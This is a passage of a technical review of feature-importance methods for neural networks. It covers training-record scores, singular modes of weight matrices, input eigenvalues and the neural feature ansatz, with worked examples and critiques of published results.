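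CO₂ is clearly informative on its own but adds almost nothing once light is available, so in the terms of the first section it has marginal but not conditional statistical importance. We can't determine which score is right about the original network by retraining, but we could by shuffling the CO₂ values and running that network again.

The last dataset has six motion signals from smartphones, and the network had to recognise activities such as walking and cycling. Chan and colleagues say that retraining confirms the accelerometer's x-axis as the most important signal, in agreement with the gradient scores. However, their table contains the same six F1 scores for both kinds of retraining, in a different order, so at least one row is almost certainly wrong. Even as printed, the gyroscope's x-axis alone scores slightly higher than the accelerometer's, at 0.766 against 0.763. This check therefore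 can't support the method.

Deep Feature Selection was also a weak baseline in these experiments. Chan and colleagues could not find settings that worked across datasets, so they used the defaults. The method's F1 score on the occupancy data was only 0.549 with one weight per channel.

The main advantage of the pairwise layer is that obtaining the gradients adds almost no computation to training, whereas the retraining check requires two new networks for every feature. But the record has to start before training, so Chan and colleagues recommend other methods for models that are already trained.

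### The variance of the weights

*Variance-Based Feature Importance in Neural Networks* (Rebelo de Sá, 2019) links change to importance more explicitly. The method assumes that the more important a feature is, the more its first-layer weights change during training. It measures the variance of each weight over training and combines this with the final weights.

Storing every past value would take a lot of memory, so Rebelo de Sá adapts Welford's algorithm, which needs only a running mean $m$ and a running sum of squares $S$ for each weight. When the weight takes its $n$th value $w_n$, the updates are

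$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{w_n - m_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + (w_n - m_{n-1})(w_n - m_n),$$

and the variance so far is $S_n/n$.

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are independent and have variances 10 and 1. A linear model starts with both weights at zero and learns by plain gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate of 0.001. Both weights approach 1, but the first does so ten times as fast. In the trained model, $x_1$ also contributes ten times as much variance to the output as $x_2$.

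The table compares the running variance of each weight with the summed gradient of the corresponding pairwise scale, multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training steps | Variance, weight 1 | Variance, weight 2 | Scale gradients, $x_1$ | Scale gradients, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
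| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0049 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The variance of the first weight is more than 40 times that of the second after 100 steps, but only about a tenth of it after 100,000 steps. The network learned $x_1$ early, so the first weight spent nearly all of training at its final value, which made its variance small. Combining the variances with the final weights can't correct the ranking, because both final weights are 1.

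The scale gradients are more stable, since a sum doesn't shrink when nothing more is added to it. But their final values are equal, although $x_1$ has the larger effect on the output.

Halving the learning rate has the same effect as halving the number of steps. Deeper networks also learn some patterns of inputs long before others, so stopping time affects them too.

Standardising the inputs to variance 1 fixes both scores in this example. The correct weights become 3.16 and 1, and both weights approach their final values at the same rate. The variances and the summed scale gradients then each have a ratio of ten to one at every stopping time. However, standardising can't separate correlated features such as light and CO₂.

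The optimiser can also change the record. Adam makes weights with small and large gradients move at more similar speeds, and the formula for Grad-AUC in terms of squared lengths no longer holds. If training also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, an irrelevant feature's weights drift towards zero, and this drift adds to their variance. Including the final weights should help, because those of an irrelevant feature will be small.

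A related method in brain imaging uses a weight's average over training instead of its variance. *VAE deep learning model with domain adaptation, transfer learning and harmonization* does this for 19,900 features and tests the result by shuffling the order of the inputs and retraining 1,000 times. If each shuffle is the same for every person, it only changes the labels on the features. In that case, the test compares a feature's average weight with those of other features, not with what the network would learn from uninformative data.

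### Records from sparse networks

Many published tests of training records use them to select features. For example, a user may want the 50 most useful of 5,000 measurements so that a simpler classifier can work with only those. A network used this way only has to rank the features, so it can be very sparse, with most of its connections missing.

QuickSelection, introduced in 2020, doesn't need labels because it trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its inputs from noisy copies. During training, it repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number elsewhere. It scores each feature by its neuron strength, which is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's first-layer weights.

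GradEnFS, which Liu, Atashgahi and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Supervised Feature Selection via Ensemble Gradient Information from Sparse Neural Networks*, uses labels and records input gradients of the loss:

$$I_j^{(t)} = \beta\, I_j^{(t-1)} + \text{mean over the batch of } \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right|.$$

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation that affects Grad-AUC. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9, so each contribution loses 10% of its weight at every later iteration. The last 44 iterations carry 99% of the total weight, so the final score mostly reflects the end of training.

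Averaging over even a few iterations is useful in a very sparse network. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 20 informative features out of 500, the formula that Liu and colleagues use gives each input an average of about three connections to the 1,000 units of the first hidden layer. Around 25 of the 500 inputs would start with no connections, so their gradients would be zero however informative they were. Replacing connections during training gives these inputs another chance to be connected.

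Liu and colleagues selected 20 features on Madelon and 50 on the other datasets, then tested them by training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on those features alone. One version of GradEnFS replaced connections after every batch, and the other after every epoch. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | QuickSelection | GradEnFS, every batch | GradEnFS, every epoch | Best other method |
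|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASEHOCK (text) | 90.2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | 87.2 |
| Madelon (artificial) | 70.3 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| TOX-171 (biological) | 65.9 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 91.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 85.4 | 80.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 |

GradEnFS was the most accurate method on six of nine datasets, counting the better of its two versions on each. On Madelon, the 20 features it selected gave much higher accuracy than all 500 features, which gave 59.3%. It did poorly on the biological datasets, which have fewer than 200 examples each. On MNIST, changing how often the network replaced its connections changed the accuracy by 12.5 points, even though the data and the formula for importance stayed the same.

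The potential savings are large. For BASEHOCK, the sparse network had about 100,000 parameters, while a competing method used a dense network of the same shape with 6.9 million. On most datasets, GradEnFS also approached its final accuracy within 20 epochs. However, current hardware doesn't handle sparse matrices efficiently, so Liu and colleagues simulated the sparsity by multiplying unwanted weights by zero. They therefore did not measure the savings in practice.

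### Which score selects better features

Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, compared neuron strength with neuron attribution, which is the absolute gradient of each output with respect to the input, averaged over the examples and summed over the classes. They summed each score over the whole of training, used it to select 100 features, and again tested the features with a support vector machine. The study covered 18 datasets and three kinds of network: dense, sparse with new connections added at random (SET), and sparse with new connections added where the gradient was large (RigL).

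The comparison doesn't give a strong reason to prefer either attribution or strength in general. With SET, attribution was more accurate on 12 of the 18 datasets, and Atashgahi and colleagues conclude that it generally performs better. But many of its leads were small, and the largest was 2.2 points. Strength led by 8.8 points on one set of face images and 5.7 on a cancer dataset, and was about 0.8 points more accurate on average over all 18 datasets. It also found more of the informative features in simulated data with 1,000 or 10,000 examples.

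The same study casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' explanation of their Madelon result, which is that sparsity reduces the effect of the noise features. Atashgahi and colleagues kept the score the same and found that sparsity made the selection worse on Madelon. With neuron strength, the dense network reached 84.4% and the SET network 78.4%. The dense methods that Liu and colleagues compared with GradEnFS also used different scores.

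SET with attribution needed on average 88% fewer calculations than LassoNet, a neural network that drops features as it trains. LassoNet selected the best features on ten datasets, and SET with attribution did so on seven.

### Selecting features is not explaining the network

The support vector machine does not use the network that produced the ranking. Its accuracy is evidence about statistical importance, because it shows whether the selected features carry information about the labels. A ranking can do well on this test and still be wrong about which features the network uses. In an MNIST image, for example, neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a ranking could include a pixel the network barely uses instead of one it depends on, and accuracy would fall only a little.

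An appendix to *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* shows how far the two goals can differ. It compares scores added up over all of training with scores from the last epoch or the last iteration only. These are the accuracies on BASEHOCK, in per cent:

| Network and score | All of training | Last epoch | Last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, strength | 90.0 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
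| Dense, attribution | 92.8 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| SET, strength | 93.8 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| SET, attribution | 94.3 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| RigL, strength | 84.6 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| RigL, attribution | 86.7 | 92.1 | 91.1 |

Atashgahi and colleagues conclude that using the full history gives better results. This holds for the dense and SET networks here, but the RigL networks did better without the early history. On MNIST, including the early history made almost no difference.

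For the dense network, the history is clearly better for finding useful features, but this doesn't show that it describes the finished network better. Input gradients at the last iteration describe the network as it is, at least for small changes to the inputs, while the full history averages over thousands of earlier versions. The dense network may have come to rely on less informative words late in training, for instance by memorising individual examples. A faithful score should then give those words high importance, and would therefore do worse when tested with the support vector machine.

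One could test which record is more faithful by shuffling the values of the finished network's highest-ranked features and measuring how much its loss rises. Chan, Liu, Atashgahi and their colleagues instead retrained networks or trained new classifiers, so their results don't establish which record is more faithful.

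## Singular and spectral modes of weight matrices

A training record depends on when training stops, and for one simple kind of network we can calculate this dependence exactly. The calculation uses singular modes, the pairs of input and output directions in the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix. Several methods treat a network's largest modes as the most important, and some use them to score hidden units or input features.

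### How modes grow in a linear network

A network with one hidden layer and no activation functions outputs $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two matrices changes the course of learning. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found a formula for this course, assuming small starting weights and whitened inputs (uncorrelated, each with variance 1).

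Let $\Sigma_{yx}$ be the matrix that holds the average product of each target with each input. Its singular modes link patterns in the inputs to patterns in the targets:

$$\Sigma_{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top.$$

During training, the network's overall matrix has the same modes but different strengths:

$$W_2W_1 = \sum_\alpha a_\alpha(t)\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top.$$

Each strength is a product $a = pq$, where $p$ is the mode's weight in the first layer and $q$ is its weight in the second. Gradient descent with small steps gives

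$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s - pq), \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s - pq).$$

The growth of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a mode learns very slowly while both are small. If $p$ and $q$ start equal, they stay equal, and the solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

Here $s$ is the mode's singular value in $\Sigma_{yx}$, which measures how strongly the data link the two patterns. The mode's starting strength is $a_0$, and $\tau$ is a time constant inversely proportional to the learning rate. The strength follows an S-shaped curve from $a_0$ to $s$.

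Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, illustrate the modes with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. The network learns the broad distinction first because that mode has a larger singular value.

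### Reading the modes at different times

Suppose two modes have $s = 3$ and $s = 1$, and both start at $a_0 = 0.01$ with $\tau = 1$. The last column of the table gives the ratio for a network with a single weight matrix, trained from the same starting strengths.

| Time | Mode with $s = 3$ | Mode with $s = 1$ | Ratio | Ratio with one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
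| 1 | 1.72 | 0.07 | 24.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 0.36 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At $t = 1$, the stronger mode looks about 25 times as important as the weaker one, but by the end of training it is only three times as strong. The exaggeration comes from writing the weights as a product, since the ratio in the single-matrix network is close to 3 almost from the start. The exaggeration also depends on the starting weights. If both modes start at 0.0001, the ratio peaks at more than 500.

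The ranking of input features can also change during training. Suppose a network has three independent inputs and two targets, $y_1 = 2.12\,(x_1 + x_3)$ and $y_2 = 2.5\,x_2$. The mode for $y_1$ has a singular value of 3 and involves two inputs, while the mode for $y_2$ has a singular value of 2.5 and involves one. With the same $a_0$ and $\tau$, the weight on $x_1$ at $t = 1$ is 1.22 and the weight on $x_2$ is 0.93. By the end of training they are 2.12 and 2.5, so $x_2$ now ranks above $x_1$.

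Each ranking correctly describes the network at the time it is measured. At $t = 1$ the network depends more on $x_1$, so $x_1$ has greater functional importance then. But only the final strengths match the singular values of $\Sigma_{yx}$, so the ranking at $t = 1$ is not evidence about the data.

The choice of matrix to decompose also matters. With small starting weights, the first layer's own singular values are approximately $\sqrt{a}$, so the ratio of the two modes in that layer is about 5 at $t = 1$ and 1.7 at the end. More generally, as Saxe and colleagues note, only the product of the two factors is unique.

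### Assumptions that fail in ordinary networks

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a theoretical study of ReLU networks, notes that deep linear networks can represent only linear functions. Ordinary networks have nonlinear activation functions. In a ReLU network, different units are active for different inputs, so no single matrix describes the whole network, and there is no single set of modes whose strengths we could track.

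The formula may still describe learning in some nonlinear networks fairly well. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with tanh units on 32 unrelated input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output values, and its modes grew at roughly the predicted times. They warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

Ordinary data are not white either. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and some inputs vary much more than others. Suppose an input has a standard deviation of 0.1 and determines its target, which has a standard deviation of 1. Its entry in $\Sigma_{yx}$ is only 0.1, so a network learns it slowly from small starting weights. But the correct weight is 10, so the final singular value is large *because* the input varies so little, whereas with white inputs a large value means a strong link between the input and the target.

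The theory also assumes a squared-error loss, very small training steps, and modes that don't interfere with one another. Interference is weak when the starting weights are small, but many networks start with larger ones. Adam can change the order in which modes grow.

Finally, a fully trained linear network with a narrow hidden layer of $r$ units keeps only the $r$ strongest modes. The remaining modes have zero strength, which accurately describes the network but not the data, where those modes may still carry information about the targets.

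### Large modes that the data rarely use

In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) use the singular vectors with the largest singular values to identify the patterns most important to an image classifier. They argue that the network has to amplify useful patterns for them to survive later layers, and cite earlier work in which only activations along the largest modes persisted past a ReLU.

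A singular value is a gain, though, so its effect depends on the size of the input it multiplies. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, mode $i$ contributes

$$\sigma_i^2\; v_i^\top \Sigma_x v_i$$

to the total variance of the layer's output. A mode with a large $\sigma_i$ can therefore contribute very little if the data hardly vary along $v_i$.

Suppose one mode has a singular value of 10, but its pattern appears in only one image in a thousand, with strength 1. It contributes $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ to the output variance. Another mode has a singular value of 1, but the data vary along it with a standard deviation of 2, so it contributes 4, which is 40 times as much.

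On the rare image, however, the first mode moves the output by 10, five times the typical effect of the second. If the pattern is a hospital's timestamp, someone looking for shortcuts would want to find it. The variance describes typical use, while the singular value describes how strongly the layer would respond if the pattern appeared. Neither shows whether later layers use the result.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly during training, partly justifies treating large singular values as a sign of importance. It makes unused directions fade, so the large modes that remain are more likely to be ones that matter to the network's output. Without weight decay, unused directions keep their random starting weights. For the layer with 784 inputs and 300 units, a standard result for large random matrices shows that random weights with a standard deviation of 1/28 give singular values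 from about 0.38 to 1.62, so the top mode is about four times as strong as the bottom one before any training.

A convolutional layer can be written as a matrix that acts on one small patch of the image at a time, or as one that acts on the whole image. For 3 by 3 filters on a 32 by 32 colour image, the patch matrix has at most 27 singular values and the whole-image matrix can have up to 3,072. Praggastis and colleagues use the patch matrix because the filters act on each patch in the same way, which is sensible. But its singular values are the gains for single patches, and patterns in a whole image consist of many overlapping patches.

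Turning modes into scores for single inputs is easy in a fully connected layer. The squared length of the weights attached to input $j$ is

$$\lVert w_j \rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, v_{ij}^2,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the entry for input $j$ in $v_i$. So if we weight the squared entries by the squared singular values and add up all the modes, we just get back the length of a column of $W$. These squared lengths are also the diagonal of the neural feature matrix $W^\top W$, which some researchers relate to average input gradients. The decomposition changes the ranking only if we drop some modes or weight them differently.

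### One eigenvalue for each input

*Estimating global input relevance and enforcing sparse representations* (Chicchi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conversion by giving each input feature its own eigenvalue. *Spectral pruning of fully connected layers* (2021) had used similar eigenvalues to rank a network's units for removal.

A weight matrix with different numbers of rows and columns has no eigenvalues, so the method places it inside a larger square matrix. For $N$ inputs and $M$ units, this matrix has $N + M$ rows and columns, with $W$ in the lower left corner, and one eigenvalue for each input and each unit. The network trains the eigenvalues and eigenvectors instead of the weights. The eigenvectors have a restricted form, which gives a simple formula for the weight from input $i$ to unit $k$:

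$$w_{ki} = (\lambda_i - \mu_k)\,\psi_{ki}.$$

The eigenvalue of the input is $\lambda_i$, the eigenvalue of the unit is $\mu_k$, and $\psi_{ki}$ is an adjustable entry of an eigenvector. The input's score is the size of $\lambda_i$ multiplied by a measure of the length of its eigenvector. (The printed formula takes the square root of the sum of the entries. It probably should sum their squares, since the plain sum could be negative.)

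The weights alone do not determine the eigenvalues. Adding the same number to every $\lambda_i$ and every $\mu_k$ leaves their differences unchanged, and therefore every weight too. Suppose two inputs have eigenvalues 2 and 1, all the units have eigenvalue 0, and the eigenvectors of the two inputs have equal length. The first input ranks higher. If we subtract 2 from every eigenvalue, the inputs have eigenvalues 0 and −1, and the second input ranks higher, although the network computes the same function.

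We can remove this freedom by fixing the units' eigenvalues at zero. The weights are then $\lambda_i\psi_{ki}$, so $\lambda_i$ is an adjustable scale on input $i$, like the trained scales in the pairwise layer of Chan and colleagues. Doubling $\lambda_i$ and halving the entries $\psi_{ki}$ still leaves the weights unchanged.

Chicchi and colleagues penalise the size of the eigenvalues with strength 0.01 and the size of the eigenvectors with strength 0.0001. If these penalties apply to the squares, they fix the remaining scale. The combined penalty is then smallest when $\lambda_i^2 = 0.1\,\lVert w_i\rVert$, where $\lVert w_i\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector for input $i$. Ranking the inputs by eigenvalue therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the length of their weight vectors.

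At this balance, the combined penalty is proportional to $\lVert w_i\rVert$, which tends to push all the weights of a less useful input to zero together. The penalty also shrinks the score of a pixel that is black in every image, which would keep its starting value under the unpenalised scales of Chan and colleagues.

### Tests of the input eigenvalues

Chicchi and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and real data and compared it with common importance methods. On MNIST, they supplied pixels to the classifier in order of importance score and measured its accuracy. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs tests the ranking more directly than training a new classifier would.

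Twenty pixels were enough to distinguish zeros from ones almost as accurately as all 784. This is an easy test, since a one usually covers the centre of the image and a zero leaves it empty. For fives and nines, 14 pixels gave about 90% accuracy. These pixels were in the upper right of the image, where a nine has a closed loop and a five does not. This second result is more convincing because the useful pixels are less obvious.

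In another test, the network estimated how much of a star consists of heavy elements, using the spectra of 985 stars. About 30 wavelengths, or 0.7% of the inputs, were enough to reach the lowest error. Many of the highest scores were at absorption lines of calcium, magnesium and iron that astronomers already use for this purpose. This agreement is good evidence that the method can find statistically important inputs.

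But the selected inputs depend on the penalty. With fewer training epochs and a weaker penalty, the star network had essentially the same test error but used more wavelengths. On MNIST, similar changes spread the important pixels over nearly the whole image. Each ranking could be faithful to its own network. So a low score in the sparse network shows only that the network could do without the input, which may still contain information.

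The method computes its scores from the weights without using the units' activations. Chicchi and colleagues present this as an advantage, because changes elsewhere in the network do not directly affect the first layer's eigenvalues. Ignoring activations also makes the scores sensitive to units of measurement, since a column in kilometres needs weights a thousand times larger than the same column in metres. This matters less for images, where all the pixels use the same scale.

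### Modes that need not be orthogonal

Mode decomposition learning also trains the parts of a factorisation directly, but it scores modes and not input features. Li and Huang (2023), in *Emergence of hierarchical modes from deep learning*, write the weights between neighbouring layers as

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{\alpha=1}^{p} \hat\xi_{i\alpha}\,\Sigma_\alpha\,\xi_{j\alpha}.$$

Each mode has an incoming pattern $\hat\xi_\alpha$, an outgoing pattern $\xi_\alpha$ and an importance $\Sigma_\alpha$. In the first layer, the incoming pattern has an entry for every pixel. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, the patterns need not be orthogonal and $\Sigma_\alpha$ can be negative.

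On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 100 units and 30 modes per layer, the method was as accurate as ordinary training and needed only 40% as many parameters. As the hidden layers grew wider, the number of modes needed at first increased only logarithmically, then stopped increasing.

To rank the modes, Li and Huang add up the sizes of the three parts:

$$m_\alpha = \gamma\lVert\xi_\alpha\rVert + \gamma\lVert\hat\xi_\alpha\rVert + |\Sigma_\alpha|.$$

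The constant $\gamma$ puts the patterns on the same overall scale as the importances. However, the size of a mode's contribution to the weights is the *product* of its parts, as with the kernel groups of Wang, Guo and Yue. A mode whose patterns have lengths 4 and 0.1 and whose $\Sigma_\alpha$ is 1 contributes 0.4, while a mode whose three parts all have size 1 contributes 1. If these are the only modes, $\gamma$ is 0.33, and the first mode scores higher (2.34 against 1.66) even though it contributes less to the weights.

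Such lopsided modes may be rare in practice. Li and Huang apply the same penalty to all parameters, partly to avoid this ambiguity of scale. If the penalty is on their squares and the patterns can vary separately, it favours modes whose three parts have equal size, for which the sum and the product give the same ranking.

Li and Huang tested the ranking by removing modes from trained networks with 70 modes in the hidden layers. Removing the lowest-ranked modes first preserved much more accuracy than removing modes at random, which is direct evidence that the ranking captures something about functional importance. Ranking by $|\Sigma_\alpha|$ alone produced a similar spread of scores, so the pattern lengths may add little. Comparing the ranking with one based on the product of the three parts would be a harder test than comparing it with random removal.

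Removing modes one at a time is less informative when the modes overlap. Two modes can have the same incoming pattern and opposite outgoing patterns, so they cancel out. Each would rank as important, and removing either one would change the output, but removing both would change nothing. Some overlap is unavoidable in the last layer of the network with 30 modes, because 30 outgoing patterns cannot all be independent with only ten outputs.

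The same problem complicates converting the modes into pixel scores. Summing $\Sigma_\alpha^2\hat\xi_{i\alpha}^2$ over the modes would give a large score to a pixel whose contributions through different modes cancel. Avoiding this would require first multiplying the factors together to recover the pixel's weights, which would make the modes unnecessary.

### Modes around a single input

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) scores hidden units with a measure from control theory. The method approximates the network near a chosen input, called the operating point. The matrix $B$ holds the derivatives of all hidden units with respect to the inputs, and $C$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the hidden units. Only the last hidden layer has nonzero entries in $C$, because earlier layers affect the output only through it.

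Moon multiplies $BB^\top$, which measures how easily the input moves the hidden units, by $C^\top C$, which measures how strongly those units move the output. The square roots of the product's eigenvalues are the mode strengths $\sigma_i$, and its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns over the hidden units. The score of unit $j$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(j) = \sum_i \sigma_i^{\alpha}\, v_{ij}^2,$$

where the exponent $\alpha$ is 1 in the examples. A larger exponent gives the strong modes more weight.

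The first example is a network with one input and two hidden layers of two units each. Because there is only one input, $B$ is a single column, and the only mode with nonzero strength points along that column. The matrix $C$ changes the mode's strength but not its pattern. The ranking therefore depends only on how strongly the input affects each unit, so a unit that has no effect on the output could still rank first.

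We can check each unit's score against the part of the input gradient that passes through that unit, which would disappear if we froze the unit at its current value. These parts follow from the weights and derivatives that Moon gives. The total gradient is 0.288.

| Hidden unit | Moon's score | Gradient through the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | 0.020 | 0.088 |
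| Layer 2, unit 1 | 0.075 | 0.320 |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | 0.002 | −0.032 |

The score ranks the first unit of layer 1 well above the first unit of layer 2, but freezing the unit in layer 2 would remove more of the gradient. It also makes the second unit of layer 1 look almost negligible, although about 31% of the gradient passes through that unit. Moon suggests that modes with very small strengths are candidates for pruning, but did not remove any units or modes, or compare the scores with another method's.

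The scores also depend on the scale of the hidden units. Suppose two ReLU units in the same layer contribute equally and have equal scores. With one input, making the first unit's incoming weights ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller raises its share of their combined score from 50% to 99%.

The mode strengths don't have this problem. They are the singular values of $CB$, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so the scales of the hidden units cancel. Moon does not score input features, but the natural way to do so would be to replace the patterns over hidden units with the right singular vectors of this matrix. With squared strengths as the weights, each input's score is then the squared size of its input gradient.

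In Moon's second example, which has two inputs and two outputs, the gradient sizes for the inputs are about 0.15 and 0.13 at the operating point $(0.3, -0.2)$, and the strength of the leading mode is 0.198. At $(-2, -2)$, where many hidden units respond only weakly, the strength falls to 0.060 and the mode's pattern shifts towards the units that still respond. The weights are the same at both points, so a score for the whole network would have to combine many operating points and would depend on which ones we chose.

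## Whether first-layer weights match average input gradients

Several of the scores so far reduce to the squared length of the weights attached to an input feature. This number is easy to compute, but it describes only the first layer, and later layers may discard much of that layer's output. Input gradients depend on the whole network. If training made the two agree, we could determine functional importance from the first layer's weights alone.

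Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that training makes first-layer weights match average input gradients. They called this proposal an ansatz, an educated guess about the form of an answer. Later work has proved it for some networks and disproved it for others.

### How to read the two matrices

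The ansatz compares two square matrices, each with one row and one column per input feature. The first, the neural feature matrix, is $W^\top W$, where $W$ holds the first layer's weights. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the features' weight vectors, and each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two features' weight vectors.

The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_n)\,\nabla f(x_n)^\top.$$

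The diagonal entry of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) for feature $j$ is the average of $(\partial f/\partial x_j)^2$ over the data. Because the gradients are squared, positive and negative values can't cancel as they can in a signed score. For example, the function $|x_1|$ has a signed product of zero but an AGOP entry of 1 for $x_1$.

The eigenvectors of $A$ describe combinations of features. If we change every input slightly along a unit vector $z$, the average squared response of the output is proportional to $z^\top A z$, which is largest when $z$ is the top eigenvector. For example, $f = x_1 - x_2$ gives

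$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal shows that the output is equally sensitive to both features. The top eigenvector is proportional to $(1, -1)$ and has eigenvalue 2, while $(1, 1)$ has eigenvalue 0, so raising both features by the same amount does not change the output.

The AGOP passes the reparametrisation check because it depends only on the network's function and the data. The neural feature matrix, $W^\top W$, fails because shrinking a ReLU unit's incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing weights by the same factor changes the matrix but not the function. So the ansatz can hold only if training leads to particular scales for the weights.

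### The evidence from faces

The neural feature ansatz is

$$W^\top W \propto A^{\alpha}$$

for some power $\alpha > 0$. The 2022 preprint stated it with $\alpha = 1$, and later work allows other powers. It applies to the deeper layers too, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's own inputs.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and measured the correlation between the entries of the two matrices for the first layer:

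| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.998 |
| Five o'clock shadow | 0.993 |
| Rosy cheeks | 0.991 |
| Necktie | 0.970 |

Plotted as images, the top eigenvectors of the two matrices looked the same and highlighted sensible parts of the face.

They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, where the median correlation was above 0.85. For these tests they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights from the final ones before computing $W^\top W$, so the correlation describes the change in the weights. In a network trained without weight decay, a pixel that is black in every training image keeps its random starting weights. Subtracting them gives the pixel a score of zero, but someone who reads the final weights directly would see the random values.

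Another of their experiments shows that the agreement comes from training. They trained two networks to detect glasses, one normally and one with its first layer frozen at random weights. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the frozen network made many more errors on new images. After training, the diagonal of $W^\top W$ showed the outline of a pair of glasses in the ordinary network. In the frozen network it stayed random, so its first-layer weights could not show which pixels the network used.

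The most direct test of faithfulness used a network that detects lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonals of both matrices were large around the eyes, not the lips. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips reduced accuracy by only 3.66%. Replacing the eye region, marked by the diagonal of the AGOP, reduced it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. This is good evidence that the network relied on the eyes, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too. The two regions may differ in size, so a third test replacing an equally large area of low-scoring pixels would have made the comparison fairer.

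### Balanced layers in linear networks

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the ansatz for linear networks of any depth, extending an earlier proof for two layers. They also found that the power is $\alpha = 1/L$ for a network with $L$ layers.

The proof needs the layers to be balanced, which means that each pair of neighbouring layers satisfies

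$$W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}.$$

If every layer is a single number, balance means that the numbers have the same absolute value. With $L$ layers of absolute value $w$, the input gradient has absolute value $w^L$ and the AGOP is $w^{2L}$. The $L$th root of the AGOP is $w^2$, which is the squared weight of the first layer.

Balanced layers stay balanced under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $Z$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $W_{l+1}W_l$. Then

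$$\frac{dW_l}{dt} = -W_{l+1}^\top Z, \qquad \frac{dW_{l+1}}{dt} = -Z W_l^\top.$$

Both sides of the balance condition therefore change at the same rate,

$$-\left(W_{l+1}^\top Z W_l^\top + W_l Z^\top W_{l+1}\right),$$

and the difference between them never changes.

The rest of the proof is substitution. A linear network has the same gradient everywhere, so for three layers the AGOP is

$$A = W_1^\top W_2^\top \left(W_3^\top W_3\right) W_2 W_1.$$

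Balance lets us replace $W_3^\top W_3$ with $W_2W_2^\top$, which turns the middle of the expression into $(W_2^\top W_2)^2$. Replacing $W_2^\top W_2$ with $W_1W_1^\top$ then gives

$$A = W_1^\top\left(W_1W_1^\top\right)^2W_1 = \left(W_1^\top W_1\right)^3.$$

So $W_1^\top W_1$ is exactly the cube root of $A$, at every moment of training.

Ordinary random starting weights are not balanced. For a network with a single output, balance would even require every layer to have rank one from the start. To see what imbalance does, suppose a two-layer linear network sends two inputs to two separate outputs:

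| | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Input gradient | Squared first-layer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, unbalanced | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| $x_2$, unbalanced | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| $x_1$, balanced | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2$, balanced | 2.24 | 2.24 | 5 | 5 |

The two versions compute the same function. In the unbalanced version, ranking the inputs by first-layer weights puts $x_1$ far above $x_2$, although the output is more sensitive to $x_2$.

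Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the difference between the two sides of the balance condition as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Tansley and colleagues use this to prove that the ansatz becomes true over time from any starting weights. The bound on the gap between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $A^{1/L}$ shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t/L}$, which is slower for deeper networks.

### How the power can change a ranking

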